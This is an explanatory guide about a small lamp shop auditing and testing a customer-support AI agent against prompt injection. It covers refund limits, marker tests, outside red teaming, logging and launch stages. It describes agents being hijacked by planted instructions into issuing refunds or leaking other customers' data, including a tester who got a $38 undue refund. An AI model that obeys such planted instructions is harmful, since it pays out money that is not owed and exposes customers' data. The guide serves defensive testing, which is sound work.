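A planted instruction could now trigger at most $400 a day in automatic refunds. Haddad checks the refunds every weekday morning, so a problem that began on Friday could cost $1,200 by Monday, or 0.2% of the original worst case.

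### The risk the shop accepts

The NCSC's rule is that a model should have only the privileges of the person whose text it is reading. Customers are entitled to see their own orders and receive replies, but not to grant themselves refunds, so the agent's power to issue refunds is the one privilege that still breaks the rule. A customer could plant an instruction in an email and get a refund of up to $40 for a lamp that arrived undamaged.

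Boyle, the managing director, accepts this risk after comparing it with the cost of removing it. The shop makes about eight refunds of $40 or less each day. An employee would need five minutes to check each one, or 40 minutes a day, which would cost $20 at $30 an hour. Automatic refunds save money as long as undue payments caused by injection average less than $20 a day. Staff also already approve most small claims based on a photo, so a dishonest customer could usually get a refund without prompt injection.

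The acceptance lasts six months, and automatic refunds stop if Haddad finds more than $140 in undue payments in a week, which is the same break-even point calculated over seven days. Boyle would not accept a similar chance of leaking customers' addresses, because the shop can absorb a small loss but can't take back a disclosed address.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The first design clearly failed that test, and it is still debatable whether the revised one passes, because an order history is personal data even without an address, and a refund is a payment. The agencies don't define "low-risk" in dollars, so the $40 limit is Boyle's judgment. A more cautious owner could reasonably let the agent prepare refunds but never issue them.

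### Testing each row

Lund, who wrote less of the harness than Reyes, runs the tests on a copy of the product with invented customers and orders. For each input, the rest of the audit table records what the agent can do while reading it, how Lund tests it and who is responsible for it.

| Input | Reach while the agent reads it | Exits | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | The sender's orders, refunds within the limits | Reply to the sender | Markers in the subject, body and quoted text, 25 runs each | Reyes, developer |
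| Attached photos | None, because the labelling model has no tools | None | Markers in the image, 25 runs each; only the four labels may come out | Reyes |
| Other attachments | None | None | A marker must not appear in the logged context | Dunn, head of support |
| Help-centre articles | The sender's orders, refunds within the limits | Reply to the sender | Markers in an approved article, 25 runs each; a marker in an unapproved edit must not appear | Walsh, editor |
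| Comments under articles | None | None | A marker must not appear in the logged context | Walsh |
| Order dates, prices, codes and status | The sender's orders, refunds within the limits | Reply to the sender | The database must refuse a sentence in every field | Lund, developer |
| Names, gift messages and delivery notes | None | None | A marker must not appear in the logged context | Lund |
| Web search results | None | None | The network must block any web request by the agent | Reyes |
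| Tool descriptions and error messages | None | None | After a forced error, the agent must receive only a code | Lund |

A marker is a harmless instruction to do something the agent wouldn't otherwise do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of this kind by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. One planted task was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. Others simulated serious attacks, such as running a malicious script or emailing out a user's largest files.

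Lund uses three markers, each standing in for a different kind of harm. The first is an instruction to put a code word in the reply, the second to issue a $1 refund on a test order, and the third to give the details of another invented customer's order. Lund keeps the results for each marker separate because CAISI found that an average success rate of 57% hid large differences among five planted tasks. CAISI also warned against ignoring a very damaging task because its success rate is low.

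The tests in the table need different numbers of runs. When ordinary code enforces a rule, such as refusing a sentence in a date field, it should give the same result every time, so a few well-chosen cases are enough and any failure is a bug to fix. When the outcome depends on the model, the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The model it tested dates from October 2024. Current models resist attacks much better, but their output still varies from run to run.

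One of the simplest tests, putting a marker in a customer's name, gave the most useful result. The marker appeared in the logged context, although Reyes had removed names from the order data. The harness was also copying the display name from the top of each email, and senders can set that name to anything. Reyes removed the display name, and Lund ran the test again.

Markers could reach the support agent through an email's subject, body or quoted text, or through an approved article. Lund ran each marker 25 times in each of these four places, for 100 runs per marker. The code word appeared in four replies. The agent never requested the test refund, and it couldn't look up the other customer's order because it no longer had a tool for that.

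Although the last two results look alike, only the order lookup is impossible, barring a fault in the shop's code. The refund request is uncommon but still possible, since 100 runs without one are consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't justify raising the refund limits.

Lund's markers are also weaker than a determined attacker's instructions. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the model they were testing, the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. They measured the new attacks on different tasks from the ones used to develop them, so the increase wasn't just from fitting the attacks to the test. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, so an attacker may succeed against the lamp shop without knowing much about its system.

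### Ordinary tasks and outside testers

An agent that refuses every request would pass all the injection tests, so Lund also runs both designs on the 200 old emails, with the personal details changed. The first design handles 148 correctly and the revised one 131. Of the 17 emails the revised design no longer handles correctly, four needed a web search, six had attachments the agent can no longer read, and seven came from an address that didn't match the order. At 250 emails a day, the restrictions leave staff with about 21 more emails to answer daily.

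Dunn, the head of support, accepts the extra work but asks that customers who write from a different address get a link to a sign-in form, so that staff don't have to identify them by hand. The form has no free-text fields, so it adds no new way to instruct the agent.

This part of the test also catches mistakes unrelated to attackers, such as a refund for the wrong order. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still needs standard measures of reliability without hostile inputs, so the shop has to set its own pass mark. It requires that the 200 emails produce no wrong refunds and no replies that contradict the returns policy.

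The shop then hires an outside tester for three days. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and regular reviews by third parties. The shop gives the tester the audit table and the copy of the product, so that the tester doesn't spend the three days working out how the system is built.

Large competitions show why outsiders are worth paying for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) describes a competition that tested 22 agents in 44 realistic settings. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, more than any small team could try, and over 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. The violations included unauthorised access to data and illicit financial actions, the two harms that matter most to the lamp shop.

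The tester should also record whether an employee would have noticed each successful attack. Employees at the lamp shop don't read most replies before they go out, so they would usually have to find an attack in the refund records or logs.

After two days, the tester gets the agent to request a $38 refund for an undamaged lamp, and the code pays it. Boyle has already accepted this risk, and the loss is within the limit. In three days, the tester doesn't obtain another customer's data. One person's failure is weak evidence about what a more skilled attacker could do, but the tester also checks the code that selects the orders and finds no way around it. Boyle gives that check more weight than the failed attacks.

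### The launch decision

Each owner signs for their own rows, and Boyle signs for the remaining risk. Boyle isn't a developer, so Reyes prepares a single page that lists the worst-case losses, the test results, the model version, and the accepted risk with its conditions. The signature covers only that version of the product.

The shop launches the agent in stages, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. For the first two weeks, the agent drafts replies and staff send them. For the next two, the agent sends replies itself, but Haddad approves every refund. Automatic refunds begin only if the owners can explain every refused or unusual action in the logs. Staff who check 250 drafts a day will miss some bad ones, so the first stage is most useful for collecting real emails that nobody thought to test.

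#### What the shop logs

The shop keeps the full text the model receives and produces, along with every tool call and refund decision, for 90 days. David C recommends logging in this much detail, and points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls may reveal one early. The harness alerts Reyes if the code refuses three refund requests from one sender, if refunds reach the daily limit, or if a reply contains a blocked link. The agent can't change or delete the logs, which contain customers' emails, and only the developers and Dunn can read them.

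Dunn can switch the agent off at any time, which sends all email to staff. The team practises this once before launch. It takes the steps to follow after a shutdown from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. These include preserving evidence, checking that containment works before restarting the agent, and informing the parties affected. The practices are intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, and their definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an attacker. They give the shop a useful outline but don't directly cover prompt injection.

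The shop also writes down in advance whom to call at the model provider, the email company and the payment company, because it can't rely on an official division of responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

#### How the shop receives outside reports

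The shop publishes a security address on its website and promises a reply within two working days. Reyes reads the messages, or Lund when Reyes is away, and either can switch off the agent before confirming that a report is correct. The shop named a deputy and set a deadline because of the warning that Cline left unanswered.

The security address needs its own mailbox, which the agent doesn't read. A good report of a prompt injection may include the text that caused it, and the agent could follow that text if the report arrived in the support inbox. For the same reason, staff must not forward reports there. Some researchers will write to the support address anyway, so the harness sends staff any email that mentions a security problem, though this filter will miss some.

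#### When not to use a model

David C's condition for using a model is that the remaining risk is tolerable. The lamp shop now meets it, since the remaining risk is a few $40 refunds that weren't owed. No test result could have made the first design acceptable, because one email might have exposed every customer's address.

Suppose the shop sold medicines instead of lamps. An order history could reveal an illness, and a wrong answer about a dose could injure someone. If the owner decided that even one such error was unacceptable, the shop should have people answer questions about doses, because an agent limited to the sender's orders could still give that sender dangerous advice.

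Ordinary software may also be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may carry less risk. A customer with a broken lamp could sign in, choose an order and a reason from two menus, and upload a photo for an employee to check, without a model reading anything. The lamp shop builds this form too and keeps the agent for customers who prefer to write.

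### Comparing the audit with official guidance

No official checklist covers the whole audit. NIST is working on guidance, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, that adapts its general security controls to particular kinds of AI. Its proposed uses include single agents, but there is no draft for them yet. The project got its current name in October, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

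NIST's classification of attacks is further along. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft published on November 9, defines types of attack and describes ways to reduce them. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes an index of them, and the public can comment until December 18. The shop can use it to look for attacks it has missed, but shouldn't treat its categories as final.

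| Step | What published guidance supports | What the example adds |
|---|---|---|
| List the inputs | Controls wherever information enters or leaves the system (Australian Signals Directorate) | A separate row for each group of writers, with a named owner |
| Limit reach | Least privilege and a permission check for each request (Australian Signals Directorate) | Giving the agent only the sender's orders |
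| Close exits | Email only to approved recipients (Frontier Model Forum) | Replies only to the sender, in plain text |
| Approve refunds | Human approval for high-impact actions (Australian Signals Directorate) | The $40, $200 and $400 limits |
| Test with markers | Harmless tasks, repeated attempts and separate results for each task (CAISI) | Searching the logs for markers from removed inputs |
| Use outside testers | Red teaming and third-party reviews (Australian Signals Directorate) | Three days, with full access to the audit table |
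| Sign off | A named owner for the risk (Australian Signals Directorate) | The break-even calculation and six-month limit |
| Log activity | Full inputs, outputs and tool calls (David C) | The three alerts and 90-day storage |
| Receive outside reports | Nothing specific in the multi-agency guidance | The separate mailbox, deputy and deadline |

The agencies' recommendations are broad enough that two teams could follow them and build very different products. They support limiting refunds, for example, but give no basis for setting the limit at $40. The figures in the right-hand column suit a small shop with cheap products, and another business would have to work out its own.

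OWASP's lists are more useful for finding gaps than for deciding on limits. The audit deals mainly with the first three risks in the 2026 edition, which are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. When OWASP (2026) announced the list, Steve Wilson, one of its founders, said that security should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should enforce limits on what it can access, decide and do. The shop's refund code is one such limit.

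Lund goes through the remaining entries and finds two gaps. The first is under "Unbounded consumption". If somebody sent 50,000 emails in a night, the shop would pay the model provider for every reply, so Lund adds a daily spending limit, after which email waits for staff. The second is under "Hidden context exposure". Reyes assumes that customers will eventually see the agent's instructions, and so removes a note explaining which complaints usually earn a discount.

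OWASP's separate list of ten risks for agents includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (Giskard, 2025). In the shop's original design, Haddad would have approved larger refunds from a summary the agent wrote. An agent that had followed a planted instruction could write a convincing summary of a false claim, so the approval screen now shows the order record and the customer's own email instead.

### Changes that reopen the audit

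Boyle's approval lapses when the product changes in a way that could affect an input, the agent's reach or the model's behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents throughout development and under different conditions, including changes in tools, models and access to resources. They don't specify which tests to repeat after each change, so the shop decides.

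| Change | Example | What the shop repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New connector or input | The agent starts reading messages from the website's chat window | New rows, all marker tests and the sign-off |
| Changed remote tool | The email company adds an automatic summary to each message | The comparison of logs with the inventory, and tests of the affected rows |
| New model version | The provider retires the version the shop uses | All marker tests and the 200 ordinary emails |
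| Wider permission | The daily refund limit rises from $400 to $1,000 | The worst-case estimate, refund tests and sign-off |
| New exit | Replies may include links to a courier's website | A review of what that site accepts, and the link tests |
| New writers | Freelancers get permission to edit help articles | The writers field and the approval process |
| Incident or outside report | Haddad finds a refund nobody can explain | The row involved, and every row with a similar weakness |
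| Six months without another review | Boyle's acceptance of the refund risk expires | A fresh log sample, the break-even calculation and the sign-off |

Repeating the full audit takes Lund about two days, so the shop does it only for changes that could affect every row. Correcting a spelling mistake in an article needs only Walsh's usual approval. Raising the daily refund limit would increase the possible loss over a weekend from $1,200 to $3,000, so Boyle has to sign again, even though the change doesn't make the model more likely to follow instructions in an email.

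The harness can detect some of these changes. It rejects any field it doesn't recognise from the email connector, so a new summary would trigger an alert before it reached the agent. It also records the model version with every reply. It can't detect that Walsh has hired two freelancers, and Walsh may not think of that as a change to the agent. The shop therefore adds a question to the form managers use to request staff accounts, asking whether the person can write anything the support agent reads. If the answer is yes or "not sure", the form goes to Reyes before anyone creates the account.
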